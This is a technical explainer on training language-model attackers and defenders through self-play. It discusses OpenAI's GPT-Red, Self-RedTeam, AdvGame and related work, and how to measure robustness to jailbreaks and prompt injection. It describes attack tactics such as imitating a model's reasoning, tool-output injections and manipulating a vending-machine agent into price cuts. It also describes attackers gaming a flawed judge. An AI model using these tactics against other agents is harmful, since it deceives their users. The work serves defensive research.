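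Adapters like those in ABS reduce the storage needed for past defenders, because a builder could keep ten of them as adapters on the same base model. With full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model, the builder would have to store ten complete copies, or about 140 billion parameters.

The builder also has to decide how often to use old opponents. Giving every round equal weight made the defender in the table stable, but it would also slow the defender's response to new attacks. If the attacker invented a third style after 100 rounds, that style would at first make up only about 1% of the defender's practice. The builder could instead devote half of the practice to the latest attacks and half to the full history. Once the history contained equal amounts of fiction and authority, the current style would make up 75% of the practice in each round. The failure rates would then swing between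 22.5% and 47.5%, which is better than between 10% and 60% but less stable than equal weighting.

Opponents of different strengths can help an attacker that rarely wins. Pollack and Blair compared self-play with training against fixed opponents taken from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of their original run. The player learned quickly against the weakest opponent at first, but slowed once it was winning most games. It learned very slowly against the strongest until it began to win. Self-play, which used the current champion as the opponent, did better than all three, and Pollack and Blair attribute this to the player's chance of winning staying near 50%.

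The same reasoning applies to GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. With groups of eight, an attacker that succeeds 2% of the time can learn from only about 15% of its groups, while one that succeeds half the time can learn from more than 99%. If half of an attacker's groups faced a new defender that it beats 2% of the time and the other half faced an older one that it beats 50% of the time, it could learn from 57% of its groups. The attacker would keep learning, although the attacks it learned against the older defender might be ones that the new defender already resists.

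The builder can make the pool of defenders harder to beat as the attacker improves. Pollack and Blair first raised the number of games a challenger had to win after a fixed number of generations. This worked once, but only one of ten more runs on the same schedule produced a competitive player, apparently because the others had reached the harder stages too early. They then raised the requirement only when challengers were succeeding more than 15% of the time, and all ten players became competitive. A builder could similarly retire weak defenders when the attacker's success rate passes a threshold instead of after a fixed number of steps, though the right threshold for language models is unknown.

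Researchers had brought similar ideas to language models before GPT-Red. In the Red Teaming Game, published in 2023, Ma and colleagues studied red teaming as a game between separate agents over several turns. Wallace and colleagues count it among the work closest to their own and say they scale the approach up dramatically. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Wang and colleagues that combines adversarial reinforcement learning with population-based training to defend against prompt injection. Here, a population is a group of models, or of saved versions of one model, used as training opponents.

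### How GPT-Red trains against many defenders

GPT-Red's training repeats seven steps:

1. Choose an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and what it must achieve, such as getting the defender to post a secret key to a website. Give the attacker some of what a real adversary might know, such as the user's latest message.
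3. Let the attacker test drafts on that defender and submit a final attack.
4. Check that the attack and the environment are valid, and give zero reward for an invalid attack.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. Calculate the attacker's and defender's rewards by the rules of that environment.
7. Update the attacker and the defender by reinforcement learning.

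Most environments are ordinary training tasks that Wallace and colleagues converted for red teaming. The attacker may edit a web page, an email, a calendar entry, the output of a function or a file in a coding project. In some tasks it has to put the attack in an image, such as a banner advertisement in a screenshot. Other environments cover jailbreaks and direct prompt injections. For direct prompt injections, a program can often check whether the defender broke a rule, such as one against revealing a PIN.

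The attacker trains against a population of defenders because the opening step is to choose one. Wallace and colleagues generally describe the defenders as a diverse group that trains at the same time as the attacker. For GPT-Red's run, they describe a suite of past defender models, including the most robust ones up to GPT-5.5, but do not specify how many there were or how many were still learning. The number still learning matters because the attacker can keep earning rewards by exploiting a frozen defender's weaknesses, but has to look for new ones when a learning defender fixes them.

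The run used about as much total computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety run of its kind, but they give no absolute figure, such as processor hours. This makes it hard to estimate how much of the benefit a smaller developer could expect from a few defenders and a modest budget.

OpenAI has also repeated the process across generations of models. It used precursors of GPT-Red in training its production models from GPT-5.2 onward, and the later models then became harder targets for the next attacker. This gives the attacker a pool of past defenders with little extra training, because OpenAI had already trained those models for other purposes.

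### Tailored attacks and universal attacks

A pool doesn't always make attacks more varied. Suppose that one defender resists fiction but not false authority, another has the opposite weakness, and a third kind of attack works fairly well on both. The invented success rates are:

| Attack | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| False authority | 60% | 10% | 35% |
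| Universal attack | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the attacker can't tell which defender it faces, it does best by using the universal attack every time. A larger pool of defenders could then narrow the attacker's range, since training would favor an attack that works moderately well on all of them. If the attacker can tell the defenders apart, it can use false authority against Defender 1 and fiction against Defender 2, and succeed 60% of the time.

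GPT-Red can find this out because it tests drafts on the same defender that will receive the final attack. Wallace and colleagues argue that having many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, gives the attacker an incentive to look for each one's weakness. The attackers in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame don't get this feedback before they write. Adding a pool of defenders to one of these systems might also require letting the attacker make test queries, or at least giving it a label for each defender. A label would take less compute, but it wouldn't help with a defender the attacker had never faced.

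### Evidence for training with many defenders

Wallace and colleagues support some of their claims about variety with measurements and others only with a description of what they saw.

| Finding | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Self-play with one defender often led to a narrow class of attacks | Statement about preliminary runs |
| Attackers trained without a learning defender did worse on held-out defenders and were more likely to collapse | Statement, with the results not shown |
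| Later attackers did better against nearly all saved defenders | Chart |
| Attacks found against one of nine frozen defenders did not always work on the other eight | Chart from an early run |
| GPT-Red writes varied attacks even within one environment | The researchers' own reading of attacks |

The finding about self-play with one defender is the most direct support for using a population, but the paper doesn't report a success rate, a measure of variety or the number of runs for it. The same paper's controlled self-play experiments also seem to have used a single learning defender, a smaller GPT-5 model, yet the attacker kept moving on to new strategies, and the more complex kinds of attack appeared only later in training. Training against one defender therefore doesn't always end in collapse, and it is unclear why the results differed.

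In the experiment with nine defenders, Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against each model and ran them against the other eight. Attacks that succeeded against one model didn't always work against the others. The researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to examine its opponents and adapt to them.

Part of any drop in an attack's success on other defenders could come from how the attack was selected. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of working on every defender, and researchers select it because it worked once on Defender 1. It will then fail half the time on the others, even though it isn't tailored to Defender 1, and it would fail just as often in new trials on Defender 1. To find evidence of tailoring, researchers therefore have to compare the attack's success rate on the other defenders with its rate in new trials on Defender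 1, excluding the success that led to its selection.

Even a clear difference would leave some doubt about whether the attacks are varied. An attacker could use the same tactic against every model and change only a detail to suit each one, such as the format of a fake instruction. Its attacks would fail to transfer between models, but a defender would need only one new defence to resist them all. Labelling the tactics as well as testing transfer would help to distinguish this from the use of several tactics.

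GPT-Red's environments may also add variety. Even against a single defender, an attacker that has to write emails, alter code and draw misleading images will probably vary its attacks more than one confined to chat. To isolate the effect of the defender population, a builder would train attackers against one, three and nine defenders, using the same environments and the same total number of queries, then train a fresh defender against each attacker and compare how robust those defenders are. Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison, so the case for populations depends mainly on the argument about incentives and on OpenAI's experience with earlier runs.

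### Defenders with the same blind spots

Nine defenders provide less variety than the number suggests if they tend to fail on the same attacks. Models from one company often share training data, methods and earlier versions. A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If every pair among n defenders has correlation ρ between their results on the same attacks, they provide as much information about the average success rate as

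n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent defenders. Nine defenders with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.8, and adding more defenders of the same kind could never raise the figure above 2. The formula measures information about an average and not the variety of the attacks, so it is only a guide. A builder could estimate ρ by running a common set of attacks, written for none of the defenders in particular, against all of them.

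If every defender in the pool has the same weakness, one universal attack can beat them all, and the attacker has little reason to learn anything else. Frozen defenders will never fix this weakness, though defenders that are still learning eventually may. If every defender resists the same tactic, the attacker gets no reward for it and may stop trying it, so a future defender that is vulnerable to that tactic would get no practice against it.

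GPT-Red's results suggest that models share some weaknesses. One of its strategies imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own thoughts. Wallace and colleagues say it reliably works against a wide range of models. They also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run against held-out GPT models. The attacks succeeded much more often on earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. Attacks can therefore carry over within the GPT family, especially to older models, though the test with nine defenders shows that they don't always.

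Neither result measures how closely the defenders' failures are correlated, or whether models from different companies would be less alike. There is some reason to expect models from different companies to share weaknesses too, since Yun and colleagues found that attacks collected against a small Qwen model also helped protect a much larger Llama model. But Wallace and colleagues note that attacks produced by automated searches over strings of text often transfer poorly to new models. How widely models share a weakness probably depends on the kind of attack.

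The defenders can also share a flawed judge. In one GPT-Red environment, the defender's instructions forbid Unicode symbols, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The program that checks the rule flags the reply, so the attacker wins without exposing a real weakness. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. Adding defenders wouldn't help, because the trick works on any model that answers in Chinese, and an attacker that gets the same reward against every defender learns tricks that work on all of them.

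Choosing defenders for their different weaknesses makes more sense than collecting as many as possible. Some defenders could be models from other developers. A builder with access to only one model could train several copies of it, each against a different class of attack, such as requests framed as fiction or false claims of authority. This would reward the attacker for keeping both tactics, provided it can tell the copies apart. But the copies would still share any weaknesses the original model had outside those classes, and the attacker might spend much of its training learning to exploit weaknesses that the final defender no longer has.

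## Checking the attacker during training and testing the defender with outsiders

An attacker can stop attacking hard while the reward curves still look normal, so developers need other checks. Checks on text that the run has already produced take the fewest resources. Cross-play between saved models takes more, and tests with outside attackers usually take the most.

### Checks on the attacks themselves

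The first thing to find out is how many of the attacks are real attempts. For each seed, the builder records whether the attacker refused, wrote something invalid or wrote a valid attack. These invented figures cover 1,000 harmful seeds at two points in a run:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 500 |
| Invalid attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Valid attacks | 800 | 400 |
| Successful attacks | 160 | 80 |
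| Successes per valid attack | 20% | 20% |
| Successes per seed | 16% | 8% |

If a builder divides successes by valid attacks, the success rate doesn't change, even though the defender now gets half as much practice. A rise in refusals suggests that safety training is affecting the attacker, especially if the two roles share weights. Counting refusals by topic shows whether the attacker has stopped producing attacks on some topics entirely. A rise in invalid attacks suggests that training is breaking down or that the attacker is looking for loopholes, and reading a few dozen of them should show which.

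The right format isn't enough to make a jailbreak attack valid. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the reply would give the user nothing new. They also reject attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation. Counting each kind of rejection separately would show a builder which trick the attacker is learning.

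A change in the format of an attacker's output can also be an early warning of weakness, but it isn't proof. La Malfa and colleagues found that the 7B Self-RedTeam attacker wrote out hidden reasoning before 99% of its attacks and the 7B ABS attacker before only 19%, yet the ABS attacker was more successful.

The builder should next measure faithfulness, separately for harmful and harmless seeds. A drop on harmful seeds suggests that the attacker is making its attacks easy for the defender, while a drop on harmless seeds suggests that it is swapping in harmful requests, which can raise the attack success rate (ASR) even if the attacks are no better disguised. Counting only faithful successes removes both effects, as long as the judge can recognise a faithful attack.

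Self-RedTeam sends half the seeds to the defender unchanged, which allows another comparison without extra work. If the defender gives harmful replies to 12% of the plain harmful seeds but only 5% of the rewritten ones, the attacker is making the requests easier to handle, and the defender would get harder practice from the seeds alone. The comparison stops being useful once the defender refuses nearly every plain seed, because even a weak attacker can then draw harmful replies more often than the plain seeds do.

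The builder then measures variety among the successful attacks, using tactic labels and comparisons between attacks on the same seed. Many successes with one tactic suggest that the attacker has found a real weakness and stopped searching for others. A wide range of tactics with hardly any successes suggests that the attacks are easy to resist. If the successes cover only a few topics, the refusal counts may explain why.

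### Cross-play between checkpoints

To find out whether the attacks are getting stronger, the builder saves several checkpoints of both models during training and runs every saved attacker against every saved defender. Every pairing should use the same seeds, judge and number of tries.

The two tables below give invented ASRs for two runs. The training log would contain only the diagonal, in bold, which falls from 60% to 30% to 10% in both runs.

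In the first run, the attacker gets stronger:

| | Starting defender | Middle defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker | **60%** | 15% | 3% |
| Middle attacker | 75% | **30%** | 6% |
| Final attacker | 85% | 45% | **10%** |

In the second run, the attacker gets weaker:

| | Starting defender | Middle defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker | **60%** | 55% | 50% |
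| Middle attacker | 34% | **30%** | 27% |
| Final attacker | 13% | 11% | **10%** |

Each column compares attackers against the same defender. Against the starting defender, the attacker's success rate rises from 60% to 85% in the first run and falls to 13% in the second. Each row compares defenders against the same attacker. The starting attacker's success rate falls from 60% to 3% in the first run, but only to 50% in the second, where the defender has learned very little. A builder who released the second defender because of its 10% attack success rate would release a model that the starting attacker beats half the time.

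Using a third checkpoint also helps to reveal forgetting. If the middle attacker in the first run succeeded 40% of the time against the final defender, and the final attacker only 10%, the defender would have lost a defence it once had. A low figure in the bottom left corner can mean that the final attacker is specialised or that it is weak. Testing it against a defender from a different run would help to show which.

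Nine pairings with 200 attacks each require 1,800 exchanges, which take little computation compared with a training run. With 200 attacks, an ASR of 30% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the gap between 30% and 27% in the second table would not by itself show a real difference. Ten checkpoints of each model would need 100 pairings, but a builder can save computation by running only the first and last rows and columns.

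Wallace and colleagues made a chart from their saved attackers and defenders, and it resembles the first table. This is good evidence that the attacker did not weaken in that run. But all the defenders came from the same run, so the later attackers could have become better at exploiting a weakness that those defenders share.

A test on an unrelated system that GPT-Red had not trained on reduces that doubt, though it is only one system. Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red against an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

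### Why swapping both sides cannot rank attackers

Researchers also use cross-play to compare two training methods by setting each method's attacker against the other's defender. This can't show which attacker is better, because the two pairings differ in both attacker and defender.

A simple model makes the problem clear. Give each attacker a strength a and each defender a strength d, and let an attack's chance of success be p, where

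log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Chess ratings work in a similar way. The difference between the two pairings is then

(a₁ − d₂) − (a₂ − d₁) = (a₁ + d₁) − (a₂ + d₂)

So the comparison ranks the methods by attack and defence strength added together. A method with an ordinary attacker and an excellent defender could come out ahead. In these invented results, the first two rows are the cross-play test:

| Pairing | If only the attackers differ | If only the defenders differ |
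|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1, defender 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Attacker 2, defender 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Attacker 1, defender 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Attacker 2, defender 2 | 5% | 20% |

Running the other two pairings settles the question, but La Malfa and colleagues left them out of their tournament between ABS and Self-RedTeam.

### Head-to-head testing in ACEA

ACEA, a platform that Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, can test any attacker against any defence without access to the weights of either. The defence is a filter placed in front of a target model, and it usually blocks suspicious prompts or edits the model's replies. ACEA does not train any weights, but it addresses several measurement problems that also arise in attacker–defender training.

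When the filter blocks an attack, there is normally no record of how strong it was. ACEA generates and scores the target's reply even to a blocked prompt, but never delivers it, so an attack that would have drawn out secret data still counts as strong. To check for real leaks, Shen and colleagues plant invented secrets, such as account numbers, in the target's files. A judge can then compare a reply with the list of planted secrets, and won't mistake a number the target made up for a leak.

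A defence can also get credit for refusals that the target would have made anyway. In one run of thirty rounds, a minimal filter had a perfect defence rate although it blocked nothing, because the target refused every attack by itself. A trained defender can get the same undue credit, since it may only have kept the refusals of the model it started from. The builder should therefore run every outside attack on the original model as well, and report both results.

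The choice of target mattered more than anything else Shen and colleagues varied. With the same attacker and the same weak filter, the ASR was 0% for one target and 70% for Ministral 3B, the smallest of the four targets. Telling a different target to be more permissive did not raise its ASR, which was 10% with that instruction and 13% without.

Single runs were also unreliable. Three runs of the same attacker, filter and target gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, an average of 13.3%. If each round independently had that chance of success, a run of thirty rounds would have no successes only about 1.4% of the time. The rounds therefore probably weren't independent, which makes sense because ACEA gives the attacker hints from earlier rounds. A builder testing an attacker that learns from earlier rounds should repeat whole runs, since adding rounds to one run may only prolong the effect of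 a lucky or unlucky start.

### Held-out attackers

A held-out attacker had no part in training the defender, so it can find weaknesses that both training partners missed. Self-RedTeam's results against such attackers are mixed. The 7B defender still failed on 80% of X-Teaming's goals, down from 88% before training. All the X-Teaming results that Liu and colleagues report are even-numbered percentages, which would fit a test with 50 goals. In that case the defender resisted only four more goals after training, and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

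Self-RedTeam did better against single-message attacks. This table shows Liu and colleagues' attack success rates for PAIR and AutoDAN before and after training. AutoDAN uses optimisation to search for an attack.

| Defender | PAIR: before | PAIR: after | AutoDAN: before | AutoDAN: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 29.7% | 14.8% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 30.5% | 18.5% | 55.5% | 33.6% |
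| Qwen 14B | 21.8% | 10.8% | 17.0% | 10.5% |

That fits its training, which also used single messages, but the size of the gain differed between testers. PAIR's success against the 7B model fell by 39% in Liu and colleagues' own test. When Paulus and colleagues tested the released checkpoint, it fell by 17%, from 45.0% to 37.2%. Different goals or a different judge could explain the gap. The gap is a reason not to rely on the developers' test alone.

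AdvGame's 7B Qwen defender had much lower attack success rates in the same tests by Paulus and colleagues: 7.2% for PAIR, 10.0% for TAP and 25.3% for GCG. These rates are 84%, 80% and 59% lower than the original model's. The reduction was smallest for GCG, the only one of the three whose attacks are often unreadable. The pattern was the same with Llama, where the reductions were 79%, 74% and 43%.

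AdvGame's attacker writes ordinary prose, so its defender trains almost entirely on readable attacks. Paulus and colleagues chose this focus deliberately and suggest stopping unreadable attacks with a separate filter that measures perplexity. Splitting the defence this way may be sensible, but the filter then needs testing too, against an attacker that knows about it.

An outside test also needs harmless requests, because a defender that refuses almost everything would pass nearly any test that contained only attacks. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with another safety training method, LLM-LAT. LLM-LAT made Llama almost perfectly safe on harmful prompts, but the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

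### Attacks designed after the defence

Even an outside attacker may be too weak if nobody adapts it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, after testing with fixed collections of attacks or with general-purpose methods given little compute. Nasr and colleagues instead studied each defence, then chose and tuned an attack they expected to beat it. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 proved robust.

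They used existing methods: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm in which a language model proposes the changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. In each case the attacker proposes an attack, sees how well it does and uses the result to improve the next one. They put more effort into the attacks than earlier work had, and they let the attacker respond to a finished defence.

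Two defences that add text to a model's input to keep it on the user's task show how large the difference can be. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The human competitors found 265 successful attacks against one and 178 against the other. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring.

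Three of the 12 defences involved training a model on adversarial examples, but those examples came from fixed rules and optimisation procedures, not from an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The results therefore don't prove that self-play fails, but they do affect how much we can conclude from tests of self-play. Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG with their default settings. These methods revise their attacks in response to the defender, but nobody redesigned them to target AdvGame specifically, so Nasr and colleagues would probably not count 7.2% as strong evidence of robustness.

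Self-play ends with the same weakness, because the final defender has already learned from its attacker's latest attacks, while the attacker has had no chance to respond to the final defender. A builder can correct this by freezing the defender and continuing to train the attacker until its success rate levels off. Better still, someone else could train a new attacker against the frozen model. Either test shows how well the defence holds up after an attacker has adapted to it.

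Nasr and colleagues argue that such a test shouldn't limit the attacker's computation too tightly, because a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors isn't secure. But some methods need a lot of computation. GCG, for example, can take 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find one string of 20 tokens. A small developer may not be able to afford to run such an attack on every checkpoint, but could run one before release.

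### How robust are GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 are the most extensive for any model trained with attacks from a self-play attacker. The table gives Wallace and colleagues' main results for prompt injection.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest half of a set of attacks, plus tasks and domains left out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% on each set, 89% on the best |
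| New attacks in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | GPT-Red, with queries to GPT-5.6 | ASR below 4% |
| The competition's original attacks | People | Resisted 100%, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red's fresh attacks more than 96% of the time but did much worse on some held-out sets of fixed attacks, probably because the attacks were chosen differently. The held-out sets include attacks that OpenAI selected because they had often succeeded against a defender. The 96% figure is an average over all GPT-Red's attempts, including poor ones. Wallace and colleagues add that errors in labelling and grading sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

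The perfect result on human attacks is the least informative about future attackers, because those attacks are now a fixed set and their writers had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6. Nasr and colleagues' work suggests that a defence can stop nearly all old attacks and still fail often against adapted ones. OpenAI also says that its latest models had already reached the ceiling on commonly used robustness tests, so a new defence could hardly improve those scores.

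The test with fresh attacks is more demanding, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks written by GPT-Red, the same attacker used in the test. This probably makes the ASR lower than an equally strong attacker would achieve if GPT-5.6 hadn't trained against it. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 but hadn't trained against it, so the attacker hadn't been updated in response to the defender's training. However, Wallace and colleagues point out that they tested the model without the other safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, which makes the ASR higher than real attackers would achieve.

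More recent results show further gains in the same kind of test. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, which arrive through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23%, which matches the August figure for Sol, to 99.79% for Astra. The failure rate fell to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate.

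These are averages per query, and an attacker can usually try again. If every query had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making ten queries would succeed at least once 32% of the time against Sol and 2% of the time against Astra. With a hundred queries, the figures would be 98% and 19%. Real failures probably cluster in certain scenarios, so these numbers are only a guide, but a low average doesn't rule out success by an attacker who keeps trying.

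For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI reports a stricter measure that counts the defender as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. The attackers adapt to the model's answers and had no part in its training. OpenAI says they are quite different from the attackers used in training. Astra did better than earlier models. This result is stronger evidence of general robustness than another test against GPT-Red would be.

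OpenAI also tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused most of them, and earlier models refused fewer, but the comparison is biased toward Astra because the attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. A new model with different but equally serious weaknesses would also look better on this set, because nobody had selected attacks that work on it.

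Robustness also varies with the subject. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% failure rate was still about forty times its rate on indirect prompt injections. The tests differ in difficulty, so the ratio means little, but a developer can't use success against one kind of attack as evidence of robustness to another.

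### Four kinds of independence

"Held-out" can mean several things, and a test may be independent of training in one way but not in others. Four are worth checking separately:

- **Weights.** The attacker shouldn't share parameters with the defender or descend from the same model, since related models may have the same blind spots.
- **Training data.** The defender shouldn't have practised on this attacker's output or on the collection that supplies the test.
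- **Judge.** The model or program that scores the test shouldn't be the one that set the rewards, because the defender may have learned to exploit its errors.
- **Goals.** Someone other than the developer should choose what the attacks try to achieve, or the goals should at least come from a different source than the training seeds.

The table scores some of the main tests on each. "Partly" means that the attacker, data, judge or goals are related to those used in training, or come from the same developer, but are not clearly the same.

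| Test | Weights | Training data | Judge | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak's fixed attacks | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Self-RedTeam against X-Teaming | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ABS attacker against the original Qwen | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AdvGame against PAIR and TAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 against fresh attacks by GPT-Red | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
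| GPT-5.6 on the competition's human attacks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Astra on jailbreaks from the held-out attacker | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

X-Teaming scores "partly" for weights because a Qwen model carries out its attacks. The ABS attacker scores "no" because its target is the model it was built on. The ABS attacker's test requests also come from a dataset that La Malfa and colleagues credit to the creators of WildJailbreak, which supplied the training seeds. The comparison with Self-RedTeam's attacker is still fair because both attackers had the same advantages, but it provides little evidence of how well they would do against unrelated models.

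Besides retraining Self-RedTeam with another judge, Liu and colleagues give two reasons to think that its gains aren't an artefact of WildGuard. First, GPT-4o scored the X-Teaming attacks, and a classifier from HarmBench scored PAIR and AutoDAN. Second, they argue that benchmarks such as XSTest and Do Anything Now are independent because they come with their own labels. The second reason is less convincing, because a label can establish whether a prompt should be refused, but the defender's reply still has to be classified as a refusal or not.

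AdvGame's test is the only one in the table with "yes" in every column, but it used generic attacks with default settings. An attacker's strength matters as well as its independence, and its success rate against the original model is a rough measure of strength. PAIR and TAP succeeded on 45% and 49% of requests against the original 7B Qwen, while X-Teaming succeeded on 88% of its goals. The goals and judges differ, but X-Teaming was probably the harder test, which makes Self-RedTeam's 80% more worrying than AdvGame's 7.2% is reassuring. Testing AdvGame's defender against X-Teaming would be a useful next step.

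People remain valuable as outside testers. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that experts routinely outperformed automated methods, but GPT-Red later had a higher average success rate than the human red-teamers in the competition scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't cover. A stronger automated attacker doesn't replace people's independence in choosing goals.

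A held-out attacker can also stop being an independent test after repeated use. If ten checkpoints all have a true ASR of 20%, and a builder tests each with a separate batch of 200 attacks and keeps the best, that checkpoint's measured ASR will average about 16% by luck. Over many rounds of such choices, the builder also starts to favor settings that work well against this particular attacker. One solution is to choose checkpoints with one outside attacker and keep another for a single test of the finished model.
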